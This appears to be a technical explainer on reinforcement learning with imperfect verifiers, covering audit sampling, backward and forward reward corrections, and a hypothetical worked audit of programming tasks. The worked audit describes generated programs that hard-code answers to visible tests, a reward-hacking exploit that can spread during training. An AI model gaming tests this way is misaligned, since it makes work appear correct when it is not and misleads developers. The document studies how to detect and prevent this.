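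They tested this on their digit-replacement task, where ordinary GRPO had left only 2.2% of outputs correct. When they audited every accepted output, 97.2% of outputs were correct, and when they audited a random quarter of the accepted outputs, 95.2% were. The result with full auditing is unsurprising because the developer then knows exactly which outputs are right. The result with a quarter is more useful, though each run had only 320 outputs and so needed fewer than 80 audits.

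Partial audits work best if the developer chooses outputs at random with known probabilities, because each error found can then stand for others that nobody checked. An error counts four times if the developer audits a quarter of accepted outputs, but a hundred times if the developer audits only one in a hundred, which makes the correction very noisy. Moya and colleagues' guarantee also requires accurate labels and a correction strong enough throughout training to overcome the pressure towards errors. Both conditions would be harder to meet in a larger task where people have to read the outputs.

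### Why average error rates are not enough

It might seem simpler to measure the verifier's error rates and adjust the rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe two corrections of this kind by Cai and colleagues (2025). A backward correction needs both f and t. It can replace the verdict V, which is 1 or 0, with

(V − f) / (t − f)

Over many outputs, the corrected reward averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the same as an error-free verifier would give. With t = 1 and f = 0.02, a pass earns 1 and a failure earns about −0.02. Dividing by t − f greatly magnifies random variation in the rewards when t − f is small.

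A forward correction needs only t, which a developer can estimate by sending about 10% of rejected outputs to another verifier. One such scheme gives passing outputs a weight of 1 − t and rejected ones a weight of −t. Right answers then average zero:

t(1 − t) − (1 − t)t = 0

Wrong answers average f − t, which is negative whenever the verifier is better than chance. When a verifier rejected right answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' methods raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

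Both formulas use only V, so they always give a persistent error the same corrected reward as an accepted right answer. The corrected reward is right on average over all wrong outputs, but training responds to the rewards of individual outputs. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, even when it had the true error rates. No one has tested either correction against an exploit that the model could learn to trigger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* also concludes that neither the overall error rate nor the difference t − f predicts how persistent errors will affect training.

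When t is 1, the forward scheme gives passing outputs no weight and learns only from rejected ones. Xu and colleagues propose a method based on this idea, since a failed test proves a program wrong but a passed test proves little. The idea alone offers less protection than it seems to, because rewards of 0 and −1 differ from rewards of 1 and 0 only by a constant, and adding a constant to every reward does not change the average policy gradient. Some of the probability taken from rejected outputs still goes to wrong outputs that the verifier accepts.

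Their full method also reduces the penalty on an output once it has become less likely than in the base model, and it ignores prompts where every output failed. After training on CodeContests, Qwen3-4B solved 67% of the problems within 512 attempts, compared with 51% before training and 49% after GRPO. But on a single attempt it solved 27%, compared with 25% before training and 37% after GRPO. The method therefore seems to do more to preserve the variety of the model's outputs than to make a typical output correct.

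### A worked audit

In a hypothetical example that combines these steps, a developer has 400 programming tasks and draws 50 programs per task from the base model, with the same prompts, tools and reasoning budget that training will use. The developer runs the training tests on all 20,000 programs, then runs stronger tests on every program that passed. People read the programs that fail the stronger tests, because those tests are often wrong themselves, and a random sample of the programs that pass both.

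| Tasks | Number | Programs | Right and accepted | Accepted errors | Error share q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60 | 1% |
| Medium | 120 | 6,000 | 600 | 100 | 14% |
| Hard | 80 | 4,000 | 40 | 80 | 67% |

Only 3.5% of accepted programs are wrong. But the model passes every task at the conditioned optimum, so the forecast should weight each task equally. That gives a forecast of about 18% wrong programs at the end of training, mostly on the hard tasks. To forecast q, the developer needs only the counts of right and wrong programs that passed. Estimating p, f and t separately helps the developer choose a remedy.

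Next, the developer reads the 240 accepted errors. Suppose 220 are task-specific bugs, while 20 return hard-coded answers to the visible tests and come from many tasks. Twenty in 20,000 is 0.1%, so a run of 100,000 outputs would contain about 100 of these exploits even if training did not make them more common. Since the trick works across tasks, the 18% forecast may badly underestimate how far it will spread. The developer removes it by testing each program on inputs not shown in the prompt, and adds tests for the bugs.

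A new set of samples drawn after the repairs has 10 accepted errors on the easy tasks, 15 on the medium and 10 on the hard. The new tests reject about 1% of correct programs. The error shares are now about 0.2%, 2.5% and 20%, and the overall forecast is just under 5%.

The developer judges that an accepted error does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, so the limit for q is 20%. The hard tasks are at that limit on average, but 50 accepted programs across 80 tasks are too few to estimate q for any one task. Zhang points out that a task with four accepted programs, all correct, could still have an error share of 60%. The developer therefore draws another 1,000 programs for each hard task. Of the 80 tasks, 55 produce a total of 800 correct programs and 70 accepted errors, 15 have accepted programs that are all wrong, and 10 produce nothing that passes.

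The developer keeps the 55 tasks, whose combined error share is 8%, after checking that none exceeds the limit individually. The developer sets aside the 15 tasks with only accepted errors until someone repairs their tests. The 10 tasks that never pass would contribute almost nothing to training at this stage, so the developer holds them for a later checkpoint. With 375 tasks left, the forecast is about 2%. The developer mixes the hard tasks with the easier ones instead of saving them for the end.

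During training, the developer audits 300 accepted programs at each checkpoint, weighting every task equally. At the forecast error rate, about six should be wrong. Chance alone would produce 15 or more well under 1% of the time, so a count that high would mean that the first audit missed errors or that training had changed the mix of programs. The developer would then stop the run and read the errors. If many of them use the same trick, the developer would repair the verifier and restart from a checkpoint saved before the trick spread, because in later checkpoints correct programs may be too rare for further training to recover them quickly.
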